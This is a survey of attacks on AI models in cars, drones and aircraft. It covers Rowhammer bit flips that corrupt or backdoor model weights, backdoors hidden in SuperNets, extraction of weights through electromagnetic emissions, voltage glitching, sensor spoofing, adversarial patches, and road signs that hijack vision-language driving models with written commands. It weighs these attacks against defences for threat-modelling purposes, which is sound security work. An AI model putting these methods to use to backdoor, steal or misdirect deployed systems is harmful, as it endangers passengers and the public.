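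The attack worked only if the attacker and the victim shared the card and its error correction was switched off. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA processors, the A100 and the RTX 3080, though a different access pattern might produce some.

The same laboratory then used bit flips to reach the rest of the card's memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changed entries in the page tables, the records that determine which memory each program can use. A program without special rights could then read and write all of the graphics memory, and it went on to take full control of the computer. It could also alter the code that runs the model, and changing one instruction in a shared mathematics library cut accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing the weights. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier damaged models by flipping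 a bit in library code, which defences that examine only the model can't detect.

### Attacking a compressed model without its weights

The weak point of a compressed model is the few numbers that engineers leave uncompressed. A layer multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights, but adds the products in a 32-bit total so that the sum doesn't overflow. It then adds a bias, a learned constant for each output, which most software also stores in 32 bits. Compressing the biases would save little memory because there are so few of them, and rounding them would skew every result.

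Suppose a weight's step is 0.008 and an input's step is 0.02. The bias then has a step of 0.008 × 0.02 = 0.00016, and changing bit k shifts it by 0.00016 × 2ᵏ. If the layer stores its output in 8 bits with steps of 0.02, the output spans 255 × 0.02 = 5.1. Changing bit 15 shifts the bias by 5.2, which is more than that range. Changing any of the 17 bits from 15 to 31 would therefore push the output to one end of its range for every camera image.

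Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, measured the difference. In ResNet18, a common image classifier, one random flip in the high-precision values reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points. A flip in the 8-bit values had a median effect of zero. The 8-bit values held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the bits in the six image and speech models they examined, so a random error usually lands where it does no harm. Their attack, CoarseHammer, aims at the rest:

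1. The attacker learns the model's architecture, for example through a side channel.
2. From the architecture alone, they identify the small high-precision parts. In image models these are the biases. In language models they are mostly the normalization weights, which keep signals between layers at a suitable size.
3. They test their own memory for weak cells.
4. As the victim's program loads the model, they get the operating system to place the high-precision parts on memory with weak cells.
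5. They hammer all of that memory without checking which value landed where.

The attacker needs no weights, gradients or test data. Accepting any bit in the target also makes success far more likely. Suppose the attacker has tested one gibibyte of memory, or m = 262,144 blocks, and the chance that a given cell is weak is p = 10⁻⁸. The chance of finding a block with a weak cell at one exact position is about m × p, or 0.26%. If any of b = 2,000 positions in the block will do, the chance becomes

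1 − (1 − p)^(m × b) = 99.5%

For an attack that needs 28 exact bits, Abumandour and colleagues calculate a chance of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³.

CoarseHammer was tested on six image and speech models and four language models. A run counted as a success if the model did no better than always giving the most common answer. Under ideal placement, where every bit the attacker selects flips, CoarseHammer succeeded in 81.5% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips. In simulated memory with very few weak cells, it succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while DeepHammer and two other earlier attacks never succeeded.

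The group then ran the whole attack on an Intel server with ordinary DDR4 memory. Once the attacker had found the weak cells, each attack took 24 to 32 seconds. For nine of the ten models, median accuracy fell to within 0.3 percentage points of random guessing, or below it. One of these nine, which decides whether a picture contains a person, fell from 85.4% to 50.2%, about as good as a coin toss. The tenth model, ResNet50, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, where guessing would give 11.2%.

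An attacker who knows less about the model generally has less control over its mistakes:

| Attack | What the attacker must know about the model | Effect | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneFlip | Its weights | A chosen wrong answer when the trigger appears | Desktop computers |
| CoarseHammer | Its architecture | Answers no better than guessing | A server |
| GPUHammer | That its weights are 16-bit floating-point numbers | Accuracy close to zero | A workstation graphics card |

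It is dangerous for a car's object detector to suddenly start producing random output, but other software may be able to detect that objects are appearing and vanishing erratically. A OneFlip backdoor causes no such erratic output before its trigger appears.

### Backdoors planted before deployment

Rowhammer alters a model that was clean when it arrived. A backdoor can also be in the model from the start, and then reloading the file doesn't remove it. Testers would normally look for such a backdoor before deployment, but *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) studies a type of model that makes this search much harder.

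A SuperNet contains a huge number of smaller networks that share weights, and the machine switches between them as conditions change. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car travels slowly in a storm and uses a large, accurate network to recognise signs. In sunshine it drives faster and uses a smaller network that responds sooner. An attacker might want a backdoor that works only in the network used during storms.

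The shared weights make it difficult to confine a backdoor to one network. When the researchers added a black square to 10% of the training images and taught the model a false answer for them, the backdoor spread to almost every network. VillainNet trains the target network to give the false answer for images with the square and the others to give the right one. The less a network resembles the target, the more heavily the training penalises it for responding to the square. The researchers measured resemblance by structure, amount of computation and number of shared weights. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time in the target network, close to the rate of ordinary poisoning.

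If a share φ of the networks reveals the backdoor, a defender who tests networks at random needs 1/φ tests on average to find it. Ordinary poisoning had a φ of 0.994, so the first test almost always exposed it. VillainNet lowered φ to as little as 0.004, at which a defender needs 250 tests on average and about 750 for a 95% chance of detection. Oygenblik and colleagues put the average at 66 tests across the attacks they tried.

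A SuperNet can contain 10¹⁹ networks, far too many to test. But a carmaker could limit the car to a short list of, say, 20 networks and test each one. A backdoor in any other network would then have no effect, though the tests would still have to detect the trigger's influence on the listed ones. The attacker must know the architecture and the rule by which the car selects a network, and must have access to training, such as through a shared pretrained model, an insider or malware on the training servers. VillainNet has been tested on image collections, not on a car.

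### How well the defences hold

| Defence | Attack it answers | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh-based mitigation | Rowhammer in general | Failed to stop OneFlip or CoarseHammer on DDR4 memory |
| Error-correcting memory | Single flips, as in GPUHammer | Corrects them, but a stronger attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour |
| Range limits | Flips that create extreme values | No change in CoarseHammer's success rate |
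| Multi-exit models | Searches for the most damaging bits | Up to 38.4 times as many flips for an older attack, but a median of six instead of four for CoarseHammer |
| Weight checksums | Changes to the weights they cover | No test against CoarseHammer, which targets values that many of them leave out |
| Retraining | Attacks that rely on exact weights | OneFlip's average success on traffic signs fell to about 5%, but its best case stayed at 99% |

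Most DDR4 memory has built-in refresh-based mitigation. The chip tracks rows that programs read unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers evade it by also reading other rows. A newer scheme in the DDR5 specification counts the reads of every row, but it requires new hardware.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data. On the A6000, these bits can repair one changed bit in a group of 16 bytes and detect two, but three may go undetected. Lin and colleagues found that error correction slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. NVIDIA recommends error correction as the main protection against Rowhammer on its cards.

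*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction isn't enough. Its attack produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer, including hundreds of double flips. With error correction switched on, an A6000 suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the card until someone reset it. The card also kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, and in that time the researchers' program used the corrupted data to gain elevated privileges. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that Rowhammer can also get past error correction in ordinary server memory.

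A car that loses its graphics processor fails safely only if another computer can bring it to a stop. Error correction is still worth having because it defeats the simpler attacks and counts the errors it repairs. A sudden rise in that count could serve as a warning before an uncorrectable error occurs.

Range limits cut off values larger than a layer normally produces. They failed against CoarseHammer because 8-bit models already cut off such values. In 91% of the layers that Abumandour and colleagues tested, the added limits matched the existing ones, so a falsified output at the end of its range did not exceed them. Stricter limits on each channel reduced the attack's success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs on the other five models.

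A multi-exit model can produce its answer at any of several exits along the network and uses a random one for each input, so a bit flip in a late layer affects only some answers. But most of CoarseHammer's targets in ResNet18 are near the start of the network, where a flip affects at least eight of the nine exits.

Checksums reveal changed weights by comparing a short code computed from the data with a stored one. Several published schemes protect only the layers or bits that older attacks usually target, and leave the biases unchecked. Li and colleagues add that checks usually run at intervals, so an attacker can flip a bit between two of them, and that frequent checks take up processor time and memory bandwidth. In the server test, ResNet18's biases occupied only 18.5 memory blocks on average, or less than 80 kilobytes, so a car could probably check them before every camera frame. Nobody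 in these studies tried this, and it would miss changes to the program code.

Abumandour and colleagues cite two systems that would stop the cause of such attacks by physically separating different programs' data in the memory chips. One uses 7.2% more memory on average, and the other up to 50% more.

### Conditions on a vehicle's computer

None of these teams attacked a vehicle's computer. For a Rowhammer attack on a car's model to work, several conditions would have to hold:

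- **Untrusted code runs beside the model.** On a driving computer that accepts only the manufacturer's software, the attacker must first compromise one of those programs. The risk is higher if the same computer also runs infotainment apps.
- **Both use the same memory chips.** If infotainment and driving have separate computers, malware on the first can't hammer the second. Some newer designs combine both functions on one chip to save money, which makes shared memory more likely.
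- **The memory is vulnerable.** Many vehicle computers use low-power memory instead of the types in these experiments. Researchers have changed bits in low-power memory on other devices, but each model of chip needs its own test.
- **The target is in that memory.** CoarseHammer can't reach values that an accelerator keeps in its own on-chip memory.
- **The attacker can influence where the model goes.** CoarseHammer relied on how Linux reuses freed memory. A car that reserves fixed memory for its model at start-up, before other programs run, would block that step.
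- **The attacker doesn't already have full control.** With root access like that which Keen Security Lab had on a Tesla, malware could change the weights directly.

Weak cells also differ between chips of the same type, so an attacker would have to search for them in each car separately. That makes Rowhammer a poor way to attack a whole fleet, unless malware already running in every car does the searching. A poisoned model delivered in an update could affect the whole fleet without this search.

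## Attacks without software access: side channels, false signals and altered scenes

An attacker who flips bits with Rowhammer has to run a program on the computer that holds the model. Other attackers never run code on the victim's car. They may buy the same type of computer, open it on a workbench and measure its emissions or disturb its power supply. They may also work from the roadside, sending false signals to a sensor or changing the scene in front of it.

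### Reading a model's weights from its emissions

A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it is processing. The changing currents also produce an electromagnetic field, which a probe close to the chip can record. Timing reveals coarser information, because a large neural-network layer takes longer to compute than a small one.

To find a weight, the attacker feeds the model known inputs, predicts the emissions for every possible value of the weight, and checks which value's predictions fit the recorded emissions. Suppose the chip multiplies a secret weight by 1, 3 and 5, and its emissions grow with the number of ones in the binary result. If the weight is 3, the results are 3, 9 and 15, which are 11, 1001 and 1111 in binary.

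| Known input | Measured emission | Ones expected if the weight is 3 | Ones expected if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4 | 3 |

The measurements fit a weight of 3. On real hardware, noise hides this pattern in any single recording, so the attacker makes many recordings and keeps the value whose predictions correlate best with them.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method to recover weights from two NVIDIA Jetson boards. These small computers have graphics processors and are built into robots, drones and cameras. Earlier attacks had recovered weights only from simpler chips, such as microcontrollers.

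| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Time to make the recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Time per weight after that | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Recovered | 9,564 parameters in two layers | 316 parameters in one layer |

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports about 15 million recordings over the ten-day measurement, or 17 a second. The attacker must be able to open the device, place a probe near the chip and observe the model as it processes known inputs. They must also know the model's architecture and have an identical board to practise on.

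The team recovered only a small part of each model. In the second layer on the Orin Nano, each result depended on four weights at once, so the team would have had to try 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256 values, and it didn't have the computing power. The Jetson Nano didn't have this problem, but the model has millions of weights. Recovering five million at six minutes each would take 57 years, or three weeks if a thousand machines shared the work. Horvath and colleagues consider that feasible for a well-funded company or state.

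*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of recordings needed to recover each weight. A graphics processor runs calculations in groups of 32 threads, many of which apply the same weight to different inputs, so the team predicted the emissions of the whole group instead of a single thread. The attack needed about 100,000 recordings per weight on average, compared with 300,000 in the earlier attack on the Orin Nano. The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small test network, using inputs chosen to make this easier.

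They also used an antenna one metre away, behind glass, to pick up signals from a desktop graphics card that depended on the model's weights. This doesn't show that somebody on the pavement could copy a car's model, because the test took two million recordings and assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a group. In three published examples, the correct value for the eighth ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. The researchers write that exploiting the signal at this distance isn't yet practical and that metal shielding would block it.

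### Recovering an unknown architecture

An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can often find it through the same kind of measurement. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combines timing and electromagnetic emissions to tell image-recognition networks apart. Many such attacks can identify only architectures the attacker has already measured. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) removed that limit for Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks in small devices.

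The researchers recorded the emissions of the victim's model and worked through the model one layer at a time. For each layer, they ran candidate layers on the same chip, compared the emissions with the recording and kept the best match. Testing all 5,530 possible configurations of a layer took about three hours, so a network of 28 layers would take three and a half days, and the largest one they tested, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

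Across 18 widely used models, the method recovered 99.91% of the settings on average. A typical error was reporting 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. The method recovers the network's structure but not its weights. When a layer joins the outputs of two earlier layers, the emissions don't always show which two, and the researchers assumed that an attacker would guess these connections correctly.

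Besides physical access, the attacker needs to run their own models on the victim's chip. Anyone can do that on the development board the team used, but a car's computer might accept only the manufacturer's software. The attacker would then have to make the comparison recordings on another board with the same chip, and those recordings would probably match the victim's less well.

Emissions can also reveal a model's inputs. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues targeted the inputs to the Edge TPU instead of the model itself. They point out that such devices often process medical images or biometric data.

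### How a stolen model helps later attacks

An attacker who has the complete weights has white-box access and can test thousands of versions of an adversarial pattern on their own computer without approaching a car. One purchased device is enough to prepare attacks on every car that runs the same model.

The architecture alone is less useful but still valuable. It was all that Abumandour and colleagues needed to know about the model for their Rowhammer attack. An attacker can also train a substitute model with the same architecture and use it to design patterns that fool it, although these may not fool the original. Regular retraining makes stolen weights obsolete, but it doesn't help against an attack that relies only on the architecture.

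A partial copy may be enough if the manufacturer started from a published model. Some developers adapt such models with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged. *Kraken* points out that a thief then has to extract only those additional weights.

Designers can make extraction harder by shuffling the order of the multiplications or mixing random values into them, but both slow the model down. NVIDIA responded to *BarraCUDA* by recommending that users prevent physical access to the boards. A carmaker can't follow that advice because it sells the computer to the public along with the car.

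### Making a chip skip a security check

An attacker who has already opened the computer may be able to make it run their own software and then copy the model's files, rather than reconstruct the weights from emissions. One method is voltage glitching, a form of fault injection. A processor works reliably only within a certain range of supply voltage, so if the voltage drops for an instant while the chip is comparing two values, the chip may continue as if they matched.

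Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, attacked Tesla's infotainment computer by disturbing its processor's voltage. When the computer starts, each program checks that the next one is genuine before running it. The chain depends on code built into the AMD processor, which checks a cryptographic key against a stored fingerprint. The researchers replaced the key with their own and disturbed the voltage during that check. Most attempts failed, so a small controller restarted the computer and tried again until the attack worked. The later checks then accepted the researchers' software, which gave them root access.

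They extracted the credentials that identify the car to Tesla's servers and the keys to the owner's encrypted data, such as contacts, places visited and Wi-Fi passwords. They also tried to switch on rear seat heaters that the owner hadn't paid for, which they could attempt because the car's older software stored this setting without a signature. Tesla told them that it had required a signature since a release in late 2022. The gateway holds the settings that need a signature, and root access on the infotainment computer doesn't unlock the gateway.

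Tesla can't fix the weakness with a software update, because it lies in the processor. According to the slides of the team's talk, the attacker has to repeat the glitch every time the infotainment computer starts, although changes to the car's configuration remain. To automate the glitch, someone would have to leave extra hardware in the car. Early reports suggested a more lasting effect. *Researchers Find an "Unpatchable" Jailbreak for Cloning Teslas, Unlocking Paywalled Features*, written before the talk, quotes a promise of changes that survive reboots and updates.

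The same kind of attack works on the computer that drives the car. The Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* describes a talk by researchers who used voltage glitching to gain root access to Tesla's Autopilot computer. The computer's protections normally keep competitors from accessing its code and machine-learning models. According to Keysight (2024), a maker of test equipment, the team needed several months to tune the circuit that disturbed the voltage. For a thief who wants the whole model, that is still much faster than 57 years of calculations.

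Glitching requires taking the car's computer apart, so in a threat model it is mainly a way to steal data and prepare other attacks. An owner who wants free features can work on their own car for as long as they like. A stranger who wants to cause a crash would first need the same access to the victim's car, and could then do damage in simpler ways.

### False signals at the sensor

A sensor can also report something that isn't there because it has received a false physical signal. Zhang and colleagues reviewed such attacks and the obstacles to them:

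| Target | False signal | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Laser pulses that imitate or drown out echoes | Narrow viewing angle; nearby objects need many accurately placed points; fog and heavy rain |
| Radar | Radio waves that imitate reflections | Signal weakens with distance; the attacker must know or estimate the radar's waveform |
| Camera | Laser, infrared or other strong light | Aim; nearby objects fill more of the image and are harder to distort |
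| Gyroscopes and accelerometers | Sound or electromagnetic interference | Close range and precise alignment; effect depends on mounting and shielding |
| Satellite positioning | Forged satellite signals | Error controllable only to within metres; other sensors may contradict it |

Some attacks cross these categories. Electromagnetic interference can disturb a LiDAR's electronics or switch the sensor off. Sound can shake a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a printed pattern affected an object detector only when sound also disturbed the camera. Inspecting the pattern beforehand, or testing a car against it without the sound, would have revealed nothing wrong.

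Timing is a major difficulty in spoofing LiDAR, because an error of one nanosecond in a false echo shifts a point by 15 centimetres. To create a convincing false car, the attacker has to time many pulses to within a few nanoseconds. Newer LiDARs vary the interval between pulses or mark each pulse with a pattern, so they can reject signals that are not echoes of their own pulses.

Hiding a real object is easier because the attacker only needs to disrupt its echoes. Takami Sato and colleagues tested this in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2025). They built equipment that automatically finds and tracks a moving vehicle's LiDAR and aims a laser at it. It worked from up to 110 metres away and against a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. At that speed, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, about the distance it needs for a hard stop. The attack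 also worked against recent LiDARs that mark their pulses, if the attacker knew the scan timing.

The equipment has to aim itself because the sensor is hard to hit from far away and its direction changes quickly when the car is close. From 110 metres, a sensor 10 centimetres wide covers an angle of only 0.05 degrees. If the attacker stands 3 metres to the side of the path of a car travelling at 60 km/h, the direction to the sensor changes by about 0.2 degrees per second at 110 metres and 7 degrees per second at 20 metres. The car covers the 90 metres between those two points in 5.4 seconds. A wider beam would make aiming easier but deliver less light to the sensor.

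Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle while widely used driving software was operating it, showing that laser attacks are not limited to stationary sensors in a laboratory. They did not establish how the attack would work at motorway speeds or on a car that gives equal weight to its cameras.

### Patches and signs

An attacker can change the scene without tampering with the sensors, for example by placing a printed adversarial pattern, or patch, on a sign or vehicle. The car's view of the patch changes with distance, angle and light, so attackers optimise a single fixed pattern over many simulated views. This makes the patch more reliable but does not guarantee that it works in every frame.

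In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks of this kind on commercial cars' sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car. Most didn't work on other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research on academic models had suggested.

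One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign after they have detected it. Suppose a patch hides a stop sign in 95% of frames, the car takes 20 frames as it approaches, and the result in each frame is independent. The chance that the car never detects the sign is

0.95²⁰ = 36%

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign. If the sign fools the detector in only 5% of frames, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A manufacturer could require several detections before the car remembers a sign, but that would make real signs easier to hide.

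### Written commands

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and can explain its decisions in words. Such a model can read text in the scene and may treat it as an instruction. Luis Burbano, Alvaro Cardenas and colleagues exploited this in *CHAI* (2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI".

Their method searches for wording that influences the model, then adjusts the sign's colour, size and position. In simulated driving tests, the signs made the model take the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of cases. In a real building, signs placed in front of a small robot car worked more than 87% of the time. These figures measure how often the model followed the sign rather than how often a car would crash, since another part of the car, such as an independent emergency brake, could still prevent a collision.

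A written command only has to be legible to the model, so its exact pixels matter less than those of a conventional adversarial patch. The attacker can also improve the wording by observing the model's outputs, without knowing its weights. Designers can't make the model ignore all text, because a car has to obey notices such as "road closed". They need another way to check whether a sign has authority, such as comparing it with a map or asking remote staff.

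### Diverting a car instead of crashing it

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Abdo and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, an attack that leads a driverless car to a place the attacker has chosen. The passenger might not notice, especially in an unfamiliar city, because the car keeps driving normally.

The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim, with a screen on the back of their vehicle that could pass for advertising. Beforehand, they prepare a set of patches, each of which makes the victim's driving model steer by a different amount. A rear camera on the attacker's vehicle measures how the victim responds. If the victim starts to turn left when the attacker wants it to go straight, the screen changes to a patch that steers it to the right. At a red light, the screen switches off so the victim stops as usual.

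Sun and colleagues tested JackZebra in CARLA, a driving simulator, against SimLingo, a driving system based on a vision-language model. They counted a diversion as successful if the victim vehicle came within a few metres of the attacker's chosen destination.

| Junctions on the route | Average length | Successful diversions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 metres | 12 of 13 |
| 2 | 135 metres | 12 of 13 |
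| 3 | 175 metres | 10 of 13 |
| Total | | 34 of 39 |

Three of the five failures happened at turns sharper than 90 degrees, which the patches couldn't induce. In the other two, the simulation software crashed. The researchers also tried different weather on a single route. Hard rain blurred the patch, and low sun under a cloudy sky changed its colours. The victim followed only 55% of the route in those conditions and all of it in the others. Heavy traffic made no difference.

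The diverted cars braked hard less often than undisturbed cars on the same routes, probably because the attacker kept a steady distance ahead of them. They ran no red lights in the cases the team checked, but at two of five stop signs they failed to make a second stop after the attacker's vehicle moved off. A passenger or remote operator watching for rough driving would have had little reason to intervene.

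The routes were short, however. If the chance of success at each junction were 12 in 13, the chance of getting a car through ten junctions would be (12/13)¹⁰, or 45%. The victim car also keeps trying to return to its own route, so the attacker has to stay in front until the end. Because JackZebra doesn't interfere with satellite positioning, an operator could compare the car's position with its planned route and notice the wrong turn at the first junction. The car's software could make the same check and stop.

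In these tests, Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's driving system from the vehicle's make and model and from public information, and the patches were designed for SimLingo. To attack a company's secret driving model, the attacker would have to steal it first or hope that patches designed for a similar model also work.

### Do such attacks survive fusion, tracking and motion?

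Critics object that an attack's success on one camera image or one laser scan is weak evidence of how it would affect a complete car. If a laser hides a van from the LiDAR, the camera may still detect the van. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, and researchers had tested only four of them on a system that combined several sensors.

Because of the tracker, an attacker also has to keep up the deception while the car moves. In one experiment in the review, misleading a car's prediction of another vehicle's path was much harder for six frames than for one.

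Complete driving systems also contain safeguards that simplified test versions leave out. Baidu's Apollo, for instance, doesn't predict a path for an object that is barely moving. Zhang and colleagues point out that this would defeat a published attack in which objects around a parked car make the car appear about to drive off. Apollo also relies mainly on lane markings to predict other vehicles' paths, and only uses the neural network that attackers have fooled when an object is close and the markings are unclear.

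But additional software can also create weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues took recorded traffic data and changed the label on a nearby object from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and dropped the car, along with the history of its movements. The new track was too short for a prediction, so the system had no forecast for a vehicle that was detected throughout. An attacker would need less precise control to change the label than to hide the object. The test used research software, and other trackers may handle a changed label better.

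Vehicle motion is now the weakest reason to doubt that these attacks are practical. Sato and colleagues kept a laser aimed at a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, and JackZebra corrects its errors as the attacking and target cars move. A screen can switch to a different patch when the current one stops working, so no single patch has to work from every angle, as a fixed one must.

The argument about tracking doesn't apply to every car either. JackZebra targets cars in which one network turns camera images into driving commands, and these may have no separate tracker for the attacker to overcome. The point about sensor fusion still holds, because SimLingo drives mainly by camera and JackZebra was therefore not tested against a LiDAR that contradicted the image. The two studies of vision-language models share several authors, including Burbano and Cardenas, so they are not fully independent evidence.

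A fixed patch is therefore a modest threat to a car that combines several types of sensor, and a more serious one to a car that depends on cameras and a single network. Nobody has yet tested an attack by someone without inside knowledge on a moving production car whose other sensors are working and can contradict the false data. Until then, a threat model for a camera-based car should treat these attacks as possible, and one for a car with several sensors should state which of them would have to fail together.

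### Compared with malware

| | Persistence | Scale | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Until someone removes it; can stay dormant | Up to a whole fleet through an update | Code and logs, unless it erases them |
| Measuring emissions | Changes nothing in the device | One device can reveal a model that the whole fleet uses | None in the victims' cars |
| Voltage glitching | Until the next restart, though stolen data stays stolen | One opened computer at a time | Opened casing, added wires |
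| False signals | Ends with the transmission | Vehicles within range, often one at a time | No object left behind; perhaps unusual raw sensor data |
| Altered scenes | As long as the object is in view | Every susceptible vehicle that passes | The object itself, and camera recordings of it |

Of these methods, only malware lets an attacker choose the moment and strike many cars from a distance, but it needs a way into the cars' software, which the manufacturer can close with an update. An update can't remove an altered road sign, and a sign that fools one AI model may affect every passing car that uses that model until someone takes the sign down. Attackers can also combine methods. For example, they could glitch a car computer they have bought, copy its AI model and design an adversarial patch to fool the rest of the fleet, all without software access to a victim's car.

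An attacker at the roadside takes a greater personal risk than one who works through the internet. In JackZebra, the attacker's vehicle stays in front of the victim's camera throughout the attack, usually with its number plate visible. This footage can help investigators only if the victim's car saves it. If the car stores only its list of detected objects, investigators will find a record of an ordinary vehicle ahead, but not what its screen displayed.

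## Assessing aircraft and drones

A car that can no longer rely on its sensors can usually brake to a stop within seconds, but an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, which can take hours over an ocean. In the air, failing safely therefore means flying on with the instruments that still work, so airliners have several independent ones and two pilots to compare them. A small drone can land almost anywhere, but it needs a constant stream of good sensor readings to stay upright.

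### Separate networks and certified software

Engineers divide an airliner's networks into three domains to keep someone who breaks into the seat-back screens from reaching the flight controls. In its 2008 conditions for the Boeing 787, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed the domains as flight control and navigation, the airline's business and administration, and passengers' entertainment and internet access.

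Older aircraft connected flight-critical systems through dedicated wiring, physically separate from the passengers' network. Newer designs run internet protocols over a shared backbone, so separation depends largely on gateways and software. The satellite communications specialist Peter Lemme explained in Avionics Magazine's *Cockpit Avionics at Risk, GAO Report Says* (2015) that one broadband radio may have to serve all three domains while keeping them isolated.

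Boeing and outside security researchers disagree about whether this separation holds on the 787. *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (2019), by Ruben Santamarta of the security firm IOActive, draws on leaked Boeing code to describe possible paths from the passenger domain, and from outside networks, to the flight-control domain. Boeing replied that it had tested the claims in laboratories and on an aircraft, and that existing defences blocked the attacks. In *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787* (2019), the security expert Bruce Schneier said he would bet money that Boeing was wrong. But Santamarta acknowledged in WIRED's *A Boeing Code Leak Exposes Security Flaws Deep in a 787's Guts* that he had no aircraft on which to confirm his findings. He found flaws in the code of individual components and inferred the complete path to the flight controls.

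Small aircraft have weaker barriers. Some use a CAN bus like the one in cars, and Rapid7's *New Research* (2019) describes how little security the bus provides in these aircraft.

Flight software also has a design assurance level, from A to E, based on the harm its failure could cause. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Its developers must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and test every condition that affects a decision in that code. A neural network fits this scheme badly because a requirement such as "find the runway" can't be traced to particular weights. The levels address design mistakes, not false inputs, so certified software that receives a false altitude will still process it as specified.

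### Where aircraft use learned components

Regulators don't appear to have approved a neural network for any flight-critical function on an airliner. In 2024 the European regulator, EASA, published guidance for machine-learning systems that assist a crew or work alongside it. The guidance covers only systems whose training ends before they enter service, and it leaves more autonomous systems to later guidance.

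| Function | Possible role for a learned model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Choosing when to climb or descend | Research; the standard system uses a stored table |
| Landing by camera | Finding the runway in the image | Test flights |
| Cargo flight without a pilot on board | Detecting other aircraft and obstacles | Test flights, some with conventional software only |
| Small drones | Following people, avoiding obstacles, finding a landing pad | In use, mostly without certified software |

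In collision avoidance, conventional and learned software can be closely related. The new standard, ACAS X, is due to replace the present system over the coming years. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, used a computer to work out the best advice for each situation, and stored the answers in a large table. Researchers later trained neural networks to reproduce such a table for drones in about a thousandth of the memory, and proved that the networks always give safe advice in certain situations. The proofs assume that the reported position of the other aircraft is correct.

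### Laptops, updates and suppliers

Malware is more likely to reach an airliner through maintenance or data loading than from a passenger seat. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, named malicious software uploads, missing patches and insecure suppliers among the main weaknesses. In July 2026, the GAO wrote in another report with the same title that there had still been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that control and navigate an aircraft.

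| Route | What an attacker might change | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance laptop | Fault records, or software waiting to be loaded | Access to the laptop; checks when the aircraft loads the software |
| Data loading | Flight software, maps and, in future, a model's weights | Digital signatures, which older aircraft may lack |
| Electronic flight bag (the pilots' tablet) | Take-off speeds and weight calculations | Cross-checks by the crew |
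| Suppliers | A component or update before the manufacturer signs it | The manufacturer's own tests |
| Ground stations | Flight plans and text messages to the cockpit | Pilots who notice an odd instruction |

An attacker who targets the pilots' tablet doesn't need access to the aircraft's networks, because pilots copy the tablet's figures into the flight computer themselves. In 2024 the British security firm Pen Test Partners reported that Flysmart+, a set of tablet apps from an Airbus subsidiary, had an important connection check switched off. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network, for example in a crew hotel, might have been able to alter performance data during an update. The Airbus subsidiary fixed the flaw. Pen Test Partners didn't show that a crew would have missed a wrong figure.

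Text messages from the ground are another weak point. A September 2026 report, also titled *Aviation Cybersecurity*, warns that attackers could intercept these messages or fake them, for instance to cancel a flight's clearance. A pilot can query a strange message by radio, but an autonomous cargo aircraft that obeyed messages automatically would need another way to confirm them.

### False aircraft on the collision-avoidance display

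Almost every airliner has TCAS II, a system that prevents mid-air collisions. It queries nearby aircraft by radio, reads their altitude from the replies and calculates their distance from the time each reply takes. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS II warns the pilots and then issues an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots must follow the instruction even if air traffic control has told them otherwise, and on some newer airliners the autopilot can carry it out automatically.

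Replies to the collision avoidance system TCAS carry no proof of who sent them. Timing used to protect the system, because a ground transmitter had to answer within microseconds to imitate a nearby aircraft. In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) were the first to imitate an aircraft this way against certified equipment. They used about $10,000 of commercially available hardware and kept the TCAS antennas in a shielded box so that no signals escaped.

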